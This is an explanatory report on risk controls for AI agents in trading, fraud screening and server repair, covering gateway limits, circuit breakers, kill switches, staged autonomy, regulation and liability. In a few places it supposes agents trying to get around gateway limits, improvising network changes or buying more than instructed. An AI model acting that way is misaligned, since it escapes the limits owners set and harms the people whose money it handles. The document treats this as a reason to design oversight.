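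The position limit catches the problem by capping the fund's holding in any one company at $200,000, including open orders. Two purchases bring the holding to $180,000, and the gateway rejects the third because it would bring the total to $230,000. The agent has bought $100,000 of shares, five times the intended amount but a tenth of what it ordered. Checks on the parts of an order can miss an excessive total, as Citigroup's partly effective limits showed.

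A position limit works less well if it counts only completed trades and the record of those trades is delayed. If the record lags by 30 seconds and the agent sends all 20 of its $50,000 orders in one second, the record shows a holding of $80,000 each time, so the gateway approves every order. With a rate limit of one order every 20 seconds, the record shows the first two purchases by the time the agent sends the fourth order, so the gateway refuses it. The fund ends up with $230,000 of the shares, $30,000 over its limit, instead of the $1.08 million it would hold without the rate limit.

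If the position limit worked as intended and the share price then fell by 6%, the $180,000 holding would lose $10,800. That would exceed a daily loss limit of $10,000, so the gateway would block further purchases and alert the fund's manager. Without any of these limits, the loss would be $64,800.

The dollar limits don't work if the gateway uses the same false price as the agent. Suppose a faulty feed shows a $50 share at $5. The agent orders 4,000 shares at the market price and calculates that they will cost $20,000. They will actually cost $200,000, but the gateway uses the same feed, so it also calculates $20,000 and lets the order through. If the gateway also checked a second source that showed $50, it could detect the disagreement and hold the order until someone resolved it.

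Narrow permissions limit what the agent can do if it looks for a way around the gateway. The agent in this example needs permission to buy and sell shares in one account, but not to borrow, withdraw money, open another account or edit the gateway's settings.

Limits can also delay urgent trades. Selling $900,000 of shares in an emergency would take 18 orders and almost six minutes under the rules above. The manager could allow larger and faster orders when they reduce the fund's risk, or raise a limit in advance for a planned trade. If staff have to raise a limit every day, they will probably stop checking whether each increase is justified.

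### How Limit Up-Limit Down works

One firm's limits can't prevent a share price from collapsing when many other firms sell. American stock markets therefore have a circuit breaker for individual securities, called Limit Up-Limit Down (LULD). The SEC approved it as a pilot in 2012, after the Flash Crash, and made it permanent in 2019. It follows fixed rules, which are published on the LULD Plan's official website.

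The rules prohibit trades outside a band around a reference price, which is the average price of trades in the previous five minutes. The reference price changes only when the new average differs from it by at least 1%. For securities above $3, the band normally extends 5% in each direction for large companies and many funds, and 10% for most others. A large company's share with a reference price of $25 can therefore trade only between $23.75 and $26.25.

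If heavy selling pushes the lowest offer down to $23.75, the share enters a "limit state", which gives buyers 15 seconds to take everything on offer at that price. If they do, or if the sellers cancel, normal trading continues. Otherwise, the exchange that lists the share pauses trading in it on all markets for five minutes, and can extend the pause. Investors can use the time to read the news and enter new orders. The exchange then reopens trading with an auction that sets a single price, which becomes the new reference price.

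Moise and Flaherty (2017), in *"Limit Up-Limit Down" Pilot Plan and Associated Events*, studied the early years of Limit Up-Limit Down for the SEC. Most limit states ended within the 15-second wait, which avoided many full pauses. After a pause, prices tended to return to the earlier band, which suggests that some moves came from a temporary shortage of orders. But the number of cancelled trades, which the study used to estimate clearly mistaken ones, was no lower than under the simpler circuit breakers it replaced. The comparison doesn't show what would have happened without any circuit breaker.

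A price-band system can miss a slow fall because its reference price follows the market down. If a share loses 0.5% every minute, its price stays within about 3% of the reference price and never reaches a 5% band, even though it falls 26% in an hour. An investor whose agent keeps buying as the price falls still needs a position limit and a loss limit.

### What went wrong on 24 August 2015

On 24 August 2015, trading halts made it harder for investors to value some funds. This shows how a pause can interfere with the trading that would correct a bad price, although the exchanges were applying fixed rules and the event is not evidence about language-model agents.

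The trouble was worst in exchange-traded funds, or ETFs, which hold a basket of shares and are themselves traded on an exchange. If an ETF costs $80 and the shares it holds are worth $100, a trader can profit by buying the fund and selling the shares. This normally keeps the two prices close, but the trader has to know both prices and be able to trade at them.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015) reconstructs that morning's trading. According to its summary, reprinted in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*, a leading ETF that tracks the S&P 500 had fallen 7.8% below Friday's close by 9:35 a.m., five minutes after the market opened, but had recovered past its opening price by 9:40. The New York Stock Exchange, which uses some manual steps to open shares on volatile days, had opened only 38% of its S&P 500 companies by 9:35.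 Traders therefore lacked current prices from the main exchange for many of the shares inside the funds.

The SEC's note counted 1,278 trading halts that day, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. Financial Advisor reports that more than 1,000 of them affected 327 exchange-traded products, a category that includes ETFs. That is an average of about three halts per product.

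Many of the halts slowed the recovery. Nadig (2015), in *Key Findings on the SEC's August 24 Data Dump*, points out that 60% of the halts came while prices were rising from their lows. NYSE Arca, the exchange that listed many of the funds, also restricted how far a price could move when trading reopened.

This delays a recovery. Suppose a fund has fallen to $70 while its shares are worth $100. It can reopen at most 5% higher, and a further rise of 5% triggers another pause. The fund needs four pauses, or at least 20 minutes, to get back to $100. Someone who sells in the meantime may receive far less than the shares are worth, even though buyers would pay more.

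A separate circuit breaker for the whole market did not trigger, partly because it relied on old prices. It would have stopped trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 had fallen by 7%. The official index still used Friday's closing prices for companies whose shares had not yet opened on the New York Stock Exchange. The index was down only 5.2%, while the ETF's holdings were down 8% at real-time prices. A market-wide pause might have given the remaining shares time to open, or it might have delayed the recovery further.

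The halts were also a symptom of the turmoil, so their number doesn't show how much harm they caused. Gerig and Murphy (2016), in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, found that ETFs with the largest jumps in trading volume were seven times as likely to pause as those with the smallest. ETFs with the largest drops in available orders were five times as likely to pause as those with the smallest drops. Of the ETFs in their sample that paused, 78% first did so in the opening 15 minutes, when the bands were twice their normal width. Late openings can't explain every steep fall either. Financial Advisor notes that a fund tracking Nasdaq shares also fell much further than its holdings, although those shares opened on time.

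ICI, which represents fund companies, argued that the halts worked but the exchanges' uncoordinated reopening rules did not. Fund companies had an interest in blaming the exchanges, but later changes support part of its argument. In January 2017, the SEC approved a modified process for reopening after a pause (Federal Register, 2017). Another amendment changed how exchanges set the first reference price when a security doesn't trade in the opening auction. After it took effect, pauses became more than 75% less frequent, according to Hughes's *The Effect of Amendment 10 of the "Limit Up-Limit Down" Pilot Plan*.

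A firm that pauses its AI system also needs a rule for restarting it. The firm could check that prices are current and that the system's records match the broker's, then allow small orders before returning to normal order sizes.

### When stopping is dangerous

Stopping an AI system prevents new mistakes but also keeps it from finishing useful work. A safe fallback takes over when the system stops, and the right one depends on what the system was doing.

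| System | Danger if it simply stops | Safe fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Trading agent | The fund keeps positions without their hedges | Allow only orders that reduce total risk; keep protective orders; alert a trader |
| Fraud screen | Every payment goes through, or none does | Use an older model or simple rules; ask for extra proof on larger payments |
| Repair agent | Some servers have changed and others haven't | Finish or undo the current step; start no new one; alert an engineer |

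Suppose a trading agent buys $1 million of shares and is about to sell $1 million of index futures to protect the fund against a market-wide fall. If a kill switch stops the agent between the two trades and the market then falls by 3%, the fund loses about $30,000 that the hedge would have covered.

The fallback should therefore let the hedge through. Code that blocks every new position would stop it, because selling futures opens a position. The gateway therefore has to calculate how each order changes the fund's total risk, which requires accurate records from the broker. If the records wrongly show that the fund owns shares, the gateway may approve a sale that creates a new bet instead of closing an old one. Cancelling every open order is also dangerous, because some of those orders may be there to limit losses.

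A fraud screen has to return a decision on every payment. The bank in the earlier examples handles a million payments a day, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. A missed fraud costs it $500 and a wrong block costs $20. If its model goes offline for an hour, approving all of the roughly 41,700 payments would let through about 42 frauds and cost about $20,800. Blocking them all would cost about $832,500.

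During an outage, approving every payment costs much less than blocking every payment, at least until criminals notice. Simple rules that stop half the fraud and wrongly block 1% of legitimate payments would cost about $18,700, slightly less than approving everything. If criminals tripled their attempts, the rules would cost $39,600, compared with $62,500 for approving everything. The bank can also keep its previous model ready as a fallback, as long as that model doesn't depend on the data feed or server that failed.

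A repair agent is hardest to stop safely in the middle of a change. Suppose it is moving 20 servers to a new version of a program and someone halts it after eight. The two versions may save customers' orders in different formats and misread each other's data. To prepare for this, the agent should divide the work into small steps and save the previous state before each one. Ordinary code can then complete or undo the current step and leave the system in a state that engineers have already tested. But undoing the step would make things worse if the new version has saved data that the old one can't read. The system may then have to stop accepting new orders until an engineer arrives.

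Slowing down a malfunctioning system is often a better first response than stopping it. Sultan Meghji, a former chief innovation officer of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, recommends slowing the system first, then restricting it, then requiring human approval, and only then stopping it. He told American Banker's *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting* that shutting down a payment or fraud system without a fallback is itself an operational incident. But if the system is losing $1,000 a second, there isn't time to go through the stages, so operators must also be able to stop it immediately.

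### Do most banks lack kill switches?

The figure in the American Banker headline comes from Wolters Kluwer's *AI Risk and Governance Index* (2026), a survey that did not ask whether banks had kill switches. The 230 respondents, who work in American banking, answered the question "In which area of AI incident response is your institution least prepared?" Of the four possible answers, 37.83% chose regulatory reporting of AI failures and 34.35% chose kill-switch protocols, which together make 72%.

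Respondents were choosing their own bank's weakest area, so they could have chosen kill switches even if the bank's were excellent, or something else even if it had none. Random choices would have given those two answers about 50% between them. The result suggests that people in banking worry about both areas, but it doesn't show how many banks lack either. The survey also counts people, not banks, and Wolters Kluwer sells compliance software.

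The meaning changed as the figure spread. A press release from Wolters Kluwer (2026) described the 34.35% as respondents who said kill-switch protocols "aren't in place". American Banker's headline extended the claim to 72% of banks, although the article gave the original question. Wang and Saxena repeated the headline's claim.

The accounting and consulting firm Grant Thornton (2026) surveyed 950 business executives and found that banks were more likely than any other industry in the survey to say their AI controls were untested. These answers are self-reported, and banks may be more candid because regulators examine them more closely.

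A useful survey would ask banks when they last stopped each model in live operation, how long that took and what replaced it. Sumeet Chabria, a former Bank of America technology executive, told American Banker that a kill switch nobody has tested in production isn't a control. He wants banks to rehearse a plan that names who can use the switch, what triggers it, what the fallback is and who informs customers and the regulator. Corporate Compliance Insights similarly argues that, before an incident begins, someone must already have the authority to stop a model. Otherwise, even a bank with a working switch may lose time finding someone who is allowed to use it.

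### Widening autonomy in stages

An owner can expand an agent's authority in stages. The agent can begin by observing, then make recommendations, then take small actions that are easy to reverse, and finally take larger ones. The thresholds below are examples for a trading agent.

| Stage | What the agent may do | Conditions for moving forward | Conditions for moving back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | Record what it would have done | 300 decisions without a serious error; correct responses to false prices and outdated records | None, as this is the lowest stage |
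| Recommendation | Propose orders for a person to approve | Reviewers reject fewer than 2% of proposals and catch at least 80% of planted errors | A new language model, tool or set of instructions returns it to observation |
| Small reversible actions | Trade alone, with a possible loss of up to $500 per order | 3,000 decisions without a serious error; a successful kill-switch drill | An attempt to get around a limit, or five blocked orders in a day |
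| Larger authority | Trade alone, with a possible loss of up to $5,000 per order | A longer record for any further increase | The same triggers, a breach of the daily loss limit, or nobody on duty |

The planted errors matter in the second stage because a low rejection rate could mean either that the agent performs well or that the reviewers have stopped reading.

The dollar limits come from the length of the agent's record. By the same reasoning as for the fraud audits, *n* independent decisions without a serious error put the true error rate below about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. An owner who accepts an average loss of at most *a* dollars per decision can then allow a possible loss on each action of

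*M* = *a* × *n* / 3.

When *a* is $5, 300 clean decisions justify a limit of $500 on the possible loss, and 3,000 justify a limit of $5,000. Someone has to check those decisions afterwards, and at six minutes each, 3,000 checks take 300 hours. A small investor may therefore never have enough evidence to justify the larger limit.

The same formula shows why some actions should always require approval. If a repair agent could cause $2 million of damage by deleting a database, it would need 1.2 million clean decisions to justify deleting databases without approval. Restarts wouldn't count towards that total, because a good record of restarting servers is weak evidence that the agent will delete data only when it should. The tests should also include replays of turbulent market days like 24 August 2015.

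Fraud systems can go through similar stages. A new model might first score payments without affecting them, then advise analysts, then ask customers for extra proof, and only later block payments. Wolters Kluwer recommends re-examining a fraud model when its detection rate drops instead of waiting for an annual review. Because reports of fraud arrive late, a bank should also watch faster signals, such as a sudden rise in the share of payments blocked.

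A person should decide whether to promote an agent, but demotion should be automatic because a fault may start when nobody is watching. The trigger must not be so sensitive that staff learn to ignore or disable it. Suppose an agent places 100 orders a day and the gateway normally blocks 1% of them. A rule that demotes the agent after two blocked orders in a day would trigger on 26% of ordinary days. Raising the threshold to five would cut this to about one day in 300. If a fault increased the share of blocked orders to 10%, the rule with the higher threshold would still catch it within a day about 98% of the time.

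## What do the rules require, and who is responsible?

American and European law both require firms to check automated orders before they reach an exchange, whether a fixed rule, a statistical model or an AI agent produced them. The law on fraud decisions mostly concerns the rights of the person flagged. Legislators did not have customers' own AI agents in mind when they wrote either set of rules, and responsibility is least clear when one of those agents makes a mistake.

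### Trading rules in the United States

The SEC's 2010 Market Access Rule (Rule 15c3-5) covers brokers that can trade directly on an exchange or a similar system. According to the SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access*, this includes brokers that let customers send orders through their connection.

The broker must block any order that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit. It must also reject orders that seem to be duplicates or whose price or size suggests a mistake. With a narrow exception for customers that are themselves brokers, the broker must keep direct and exclusive control of these checks, so a customer's agent can't loosen them.

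FINRA's *Market Access Rule* describes periodic tests of these controls, which support the chief executive's annual certification. FINRA also requires people at a broker to register if they design or significantly modify algorithmic trading strategies.

A retail customer who writes instructions for an agent doesn't have to register or test anything. The rule applies to the agent only through the broker's controls, which protect the broker and the market more than the customer. If an agent puts a customer's whole $2,000 into one share at the normal price, the order breaks no credit limit and looks like any other.

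A firm other than the broker may apply the controls. Under the definition in Nasdaq's *Market Access Rule 15c3-5*, market access usually comes from being a member or subscriber of the exchange or trading system. Many retail brokers instead pass their orders to a wholesale trading firm. If the wholesaler then sends an order to an exchange, the wholesaler probably has to apply the controls, and it may set a single combined limit for all of the broker's customers.

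American regulators have added little specific to agents. Ruppert lists trade execution agents among the types brokers are beginning to explore, but his article creates no new requirements, and he notes that FINRA intends its rules to be technology neutral. In 2023, the SEC proposed a rule on conflicts of interest when brokers and advisers use predictive technology, but withdrew it in June 2025. That rule would have dealt with software that steers customers towards whatever benefits the firm, so it would have done little about an agent that makes a mistake.

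### Trading rules in the European Union

The European Union's standards for algorithmic trading, known as RTS 6, go into more detail about testing and staff. They are part of MiFID II, the main EU law on investment firms.

| | US Market Access Rule | EU RTS 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Brokers with direct access to an exchange or similar system | Investment firms that trade with algorithms, or that give clients direct electronic access |
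| Checks before an order | Credit or capital, price, size, duplicates | Price, value, volume, number of messages, repeated executions |
| Emergency stop | Not spelled out | The firm must be able to cancel all its open orders immediately |
| Tests | A review of the controls at least once a year | Tests before first use and before each substantial update; a yearly self-assessment; a stress test at twice the busiest message traffic of the past six months |
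| People | The chief executive certifies the controls | A person chosen by senior management authorises each release; staff monitor trading in real time, with alerts within five seconds |

RTS 6 also requires a firm to identify which algorithm and which trader or client is responsible for each order. A firm that buys its software remains fully responsible for meeting the standards.

These requirements fit conventional programs better than agents. A programmer knows when a new version of a fixed rule goes live, but an agent may behave differently after its owner rewrites a prompt or an outside company updates the language model, possibly without the trading firm noticing. It is unclear which of these changes count as a "substantial update" that requires new tests.

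On 26 February 2026, the EU's markets regulator, ESMA, published a briefing for the national authorities that enforce the standards. ESMA (2026) says these supervisors had diverged on pre-trade checks, governance, testing and outsourcing. The briefing isn't binding, but CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* advises firms to treat it as a clear statement of what supervisors expect.

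The briefing defines algorithmic trading broadly. Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on algorithmic trading* (2026) notes that an algorithm falls outside the definition if it only chooses where to send an order or processes the trade afterwards. JD Supra's *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading in the EU* adds that if the algorithm sets any other part of the order, the trading is algorithmic even where people intervene. So if an agent proposes buying 400 shares and a trader clicks "approve", the firm still has to test the agent. This seems sensible, since reviewers miss so many errors.

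A retail customer's agent can meet this definition without the customer having any duties under RTS 6. The standards apply to investment firms, and MiFID II generally exempts people who trade their own money, unless they use high-frequency techniques or have direct electronic access to a trading venue. Brokerage apps don't normally provide that access. A broker that offered customers its own agent for choosing the size or timing of orders would probably have to comply. A broker that only forwards an outside agent's orders may not count as trading algorithmically.

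### Automated fraud decisions

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, restricts software from making decisions alone when they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A bank may still let software make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, if the person has explicitly consented, or if a law with suitable safeguards allows it. The regulation's preamble gives fraud prevention as an example of what such a law might authorise. Where the bank relies on contract or consent, the customer can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

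A declined purchase may be too minor to count as a significant effect under Article 22, but a freeze on the account that receives someone's wages almost certainly counts. Article 22 therefore supports much the same remedy for a freeze as the Michigan evidence does, which is review by someone with the power to change the decision.

A company that only produces a score can still fall under Article 22. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on SCHUFA, a German credit agency whose score had contributed to a bank refusing a loan. SCHUFA argued that the bank made the decision. The court held that calculating the score was an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the court reasoned, the applicant could be left unprotected, because the bank might be unable to explain a score it did not calculate and the agency could say it had not refused the loan.

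The same reasoning could apply to a company that sells fraud scores. If a bank freezes nearly every account that scores above 0.9, the seller may be making a decision under Article 22. But the SCHUFA case was about a statistical model of creditworthiness, and a court might treat fraud differently where a law specifically authorises the check.

In a 2025 case about the credit company Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the court added that people are entitled to an understandable explanation of how such a system used their data. If the company claims this would reveal a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to a court or regulator, which decides how much the person may see. Britain has loosened its version of Article 22. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows most fully automated decisions as long as people can obtain human intervention and contest the result.

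### What the EU AI Act leaves out

The EU AI Act puts its heaviest duties on a list of "high-risk" uses. These duties include keeping logs and assigning trained people who can override the system. The list includes assessing whether a person is creditworthy, but explicitly excludes detecting financial fraud. A bank's loan model is therefore high-risk, while a fraud model that blocks customers' payments is not, even though a frozen account can hurt someone as much as a refused loan.

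Trading isn't on the list either, so the financial rules described above are the main ones that apply to it. The list does include systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce or reclaim benefits. A European version of Michigan's MiDAS might therefore be high-risk if it counted as AI, since the Act excludes software that only follows rules written entirely by people.

For operational monitoring, the list covers safety components of critical digital infrastructure. It wouldn't cover an agent that restarts an online shop's servers. Separately, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act requires banks to record, test, approve and verify changes to their computer systems. A bank could probably approve a category of routine restarts in advance, but it would have difficulty complying if an agent improvised a network change.

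An amending law postponed the start of the high-risk duties for the listed uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

### International guidance on agents

The most specific guidance on financial agents comes from the Financial Stability Board. Its June 2026 draft suggested requiring approval for high-risk actions and ruling out some actions altogether. It suggested that one or two people approve transactions above a value each firm chooses, especially when they involve customers' money. It also suggested denying agents direct access to payment systems, so that a person has to carry out the payment.

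The draft acknowledged that approval can become a formality and advised firms to investigate when staff always accept an agent's recommendations. It also advised them to give each agent its own identifier and record its transactions. It said that institutions and individuals keep ultimate accountability even where machines do most of the monitoring.

The final version came out on 15 October 2026. In it, the Board calls for clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must ask for approval and describes more intensive human oversight as critical in higher-risk uses, according to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*. The Board also removed a suggestion that firms treat agents as "synthetic employees" and now warns that agents don't reason like people and may interpret goals in unexpected ways.

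An agent's abilities can change when it receives a new tool or prompt, according to a passage from the final report quoted in PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026). This supports moving an agent back to the first stage of autonomy after such a change, as in the earlier trading example.

None of this guidance is law. The Board's decisions are not binding, and the draft states that it does not set an international standard. A national regulator could still use the guidance to judge whether a bank's controls were reasonable.

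### How the British position changed

Within eight months, British officials moved from defending their existing rules to asking for answers about agents. In April 2026, Breeden described the Bank of England's approach as technology-agnostic, meaning the same rules apply whatever software a firm uses. She said many respondents to a 2022 consultation had seen no regulatory barriers to using AI safely. But she also told Parliament that the Bank was reviewing whether it needed further guardrails.

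By June, Breeden's emphasis had shifted. In the speech where she called human approval of every agent action "unlikely to be realistic", she acknowledged that the rules "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that firms might need more sophisticated accountability arrangements. She listed several unsolved problems with payments, including how a customer consents to a series of purchases and who pays when one is wrong. She also said the Treasury planned to consult on how payment regulation should adapt to agents.

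The Financial Policy Committee was more urgent in November, when it wanted accountability, liability and redress settled "rapidly", according to the Bank of England. It also called for traceability, which it defined as knowing which agent acted, on whose behalf and with what permissions. The committee considered recent launches of consumer agents in other countries and noted that some banks had restricted outside agents' access to customers' accounts. A bank that expects to pay for an agent's mistakes has good reason to restrict access until the law is clearer.

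### Who pays for three pairs of shoes?

Suppose an American customer gives a shopping agent a virtual credit card with a $1,000 limit and tells it to buy one pair of shoes for under $300. The agent buys three pairs at $290 each. The shop and the bank see a valid card and a total of $870, and the customer wants $580 back.

The easiest solution is to return two pairs. In the EU and Britain, consumers can usually cancel an online purchase within 14 days, regardless of who or what placed the order. American customers depend more on the shop's policy. If the shop refuses, four parties might bear the loss.

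| Party | Why it might have to pay | Main argument against | How settled is it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Chose the agent and gave it the card | Authorised only one pair | Probably liable to the bank, but few courts have considered AI agents |
| Bank | Must limit the customer's liability for unauthorised payments | The card was valid and the total was within the limit | Clear if the bank's own limit failed; otherwise unsettled |
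| Agent provider | Its product did not follow the instruction | Its terms may exclude such losses | Unsettled; depends on the terms and consumer law |
| Model developer | Its model may have caused the error | Has no contract with the customer, and others built the agent | Largely untested |

Under American law, a cardholder owes at most $50 for "unauthorized use" of a credit card. Use is unauthorized if the person using the card is not the cardholder and has no actual, implied or apparent authority, and the cardholder gets no benefit from the use. The agent had no actual authority to buy the extra shoes, but the customer gave it a working card, which could amount to apparent authority.

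Software also doesn't fit the legal definition of a person, which covers people and organisations. A court might therefore treat the agent as the customer's tool and the purchase as the customer's own, or it might treat the company that runs the agent as the other person. Either way, the customer's claim against the bank looks weak, especially if the shoes have arrived.

In Britain, responsibility would depend on whether the customer consented to the payment. A bank can't prove consent merely by showing that someone used the card correctly, so a customer with a record of the instruction "one pair" could dispute it. But the bank could reply that the customer consented to every purchase within the limit. The rules on reimbursing scam victims wouldn't help, because no criminal deceived anyone and the rules don't cover card payments.

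The customer would have a much stronger case if the bank had promised a $500 limit and let the $870 through. The dispute would then be about the failure of a control the bank had agreed to provide, and nobody would have to decide why the agent acted as it did or whether it had authority.

The customer's most obvious claim is against the agent provider, because its product made the mistake. If the provider advertised that the agent would always confirm quantities, the customer could argue that the claim was misleading. If it made no such promise, it may rely on terms that warn of mistakes and limit its liability. Consumer law can override unfair terms, but a court would have to decide how reliable a buyer could reasonably expect an agent to be.

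A company will find it harder to deny responsibility for an agent it uses to deal with its own customers. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible when its chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about a refund, and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The decision doesn't bind other courts, but by the same logic, a bank that supplied the shopping agent itself would find it harder to blame the software.

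A claim against the model developer would be harder. Its model may have misread the instruction, or the provider's software may have submitted the order three times after a delayed confirmation. The customer can't tell which without the provider's logs, and running the model again may give a different answer. The EU's new product liability law covers software in products sold from 9 December 2026, but only for harm such as injury, damaged property or lost data, not for a purely financial loss like the $580. The European Commission has also withdrawn a proposal that would have made it easier to sue over harm caused by AI.

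Regulators can supervise some technology suppliers directly without settling any of these claims. Britain designated five more suppliers as critical to its financial system in November 2026, but the Financial Policy Committee judged that this regime would only partially address some of the risks from frontier AI. The regime is meant to keep services running and doesn't compensate individual customers.

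### When the mistake is a trade

An unwanted trade is harder to undo because the other party is a stranger who may already have sold the shares on. Suppose an agent told to buy 10 shares at $50 buys 100, and the price falls to $45 before the customer notices. Selling the extra 90 shares costs the customer $450. Exchanges can cancel clearly erroneous trades, but they look for prices far from the market, so a purchase at the normal price stands even if the buyer wanted a tenth as many shares.

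In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal ruled on trades made by a program that followed fixed rules. A fault on a cryptocurrency exchange had led it to execute trades at about 250 times the market price. The exchange reversed them, and the trader that had profited sued. The court held that the contracts were valid and the exchange had no right to cancel them. To decide whether the trader had knowingly exploited a mistake, the judges looked at what its programmer knew when writing the program, because it would always respond to the same input in the same way.

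That test is hard to apply to a language-model agent. Nobody wrote a rule telling it to buy 100 shares, and it may respond differently to the same input. A court could look instead at what the owner knew when they instructed the agent, or at what the provider knew about the agent's error rate. Both seem reasonable, but they could lead to different results.

### Do agents need their own rules?

Those who think existing law is enough can point out that it already covers the most dangerous errors. A broker has to block an order that exceeds its limits, whether the cause is a mistyped number, a forgotten function like Knight Capital's, or a language model that confused shares with dollars. A rule about a particular technology can also go out of date quickly. The Financial Stability Board dropped its advice about "synthetic employees" after four months, and a law would have been slower to correct.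 GFMA (2026), which represents large financial firms, told the Board that these firms had long used AI, and it favoured principles over prescriptive rules. The firms have an interest in flexible rules, but the argument may still be right.

The argument works well when a regulated firm runs the agent. The firm has to test, supervise and answer for the agent, even if it bought the software from someone else. Regulators may need to explain what counts as a substantial update to an agent, but they can do that through guidance.

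It is much weaker when the customer supplies the agent. The rules then divide responsibility among a customer who can't test the software, a broker that didn't choose it, and a provider that may not need a financial licence. Payment law adds to the difficulty because it mostly treats a payment as either authorised or unauthorised. But the owner of a shopping agent authorises a goal and a budget, and a disputed purchase may fit the budget but not the goal.

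Leaving such losses with the customer also gives the provider less reason to prevent them. Suppose an agent makes a $580 mistake once in 1,000 purchases. A program that compares each order with the customer's instruction costs the provider 5 cents per purchase and stops nine in ten of these mistakes, saving customers an average of 52 cents per purchase. But a provider that never pays for mistakes gains from the program only if customers notice the difference and switch to it.

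If the provider had to pay for everything, customers would have less reason to write clear instructions or set a sensible limit, and some might claim that an agent misunderstood them whenever they regretted a purchase. Small providers might also leave the market, although insurance could cover part of the risk.

A narrower rule could deal with most of this without regulating how agents work. It would require a provider to keep a record of the customer's instruction, the permissions the customer granted and each action the agent took, and to hand it over in a dispute. The provider would pay if the record showed that the agent had gone beyond a clear instruction, and the customer would pay if the agent had reasonably followed a vague one. A bank or broker would pay if it failed to enforce a limit it had promised. A provider that couldn't produce the record would lose the case.
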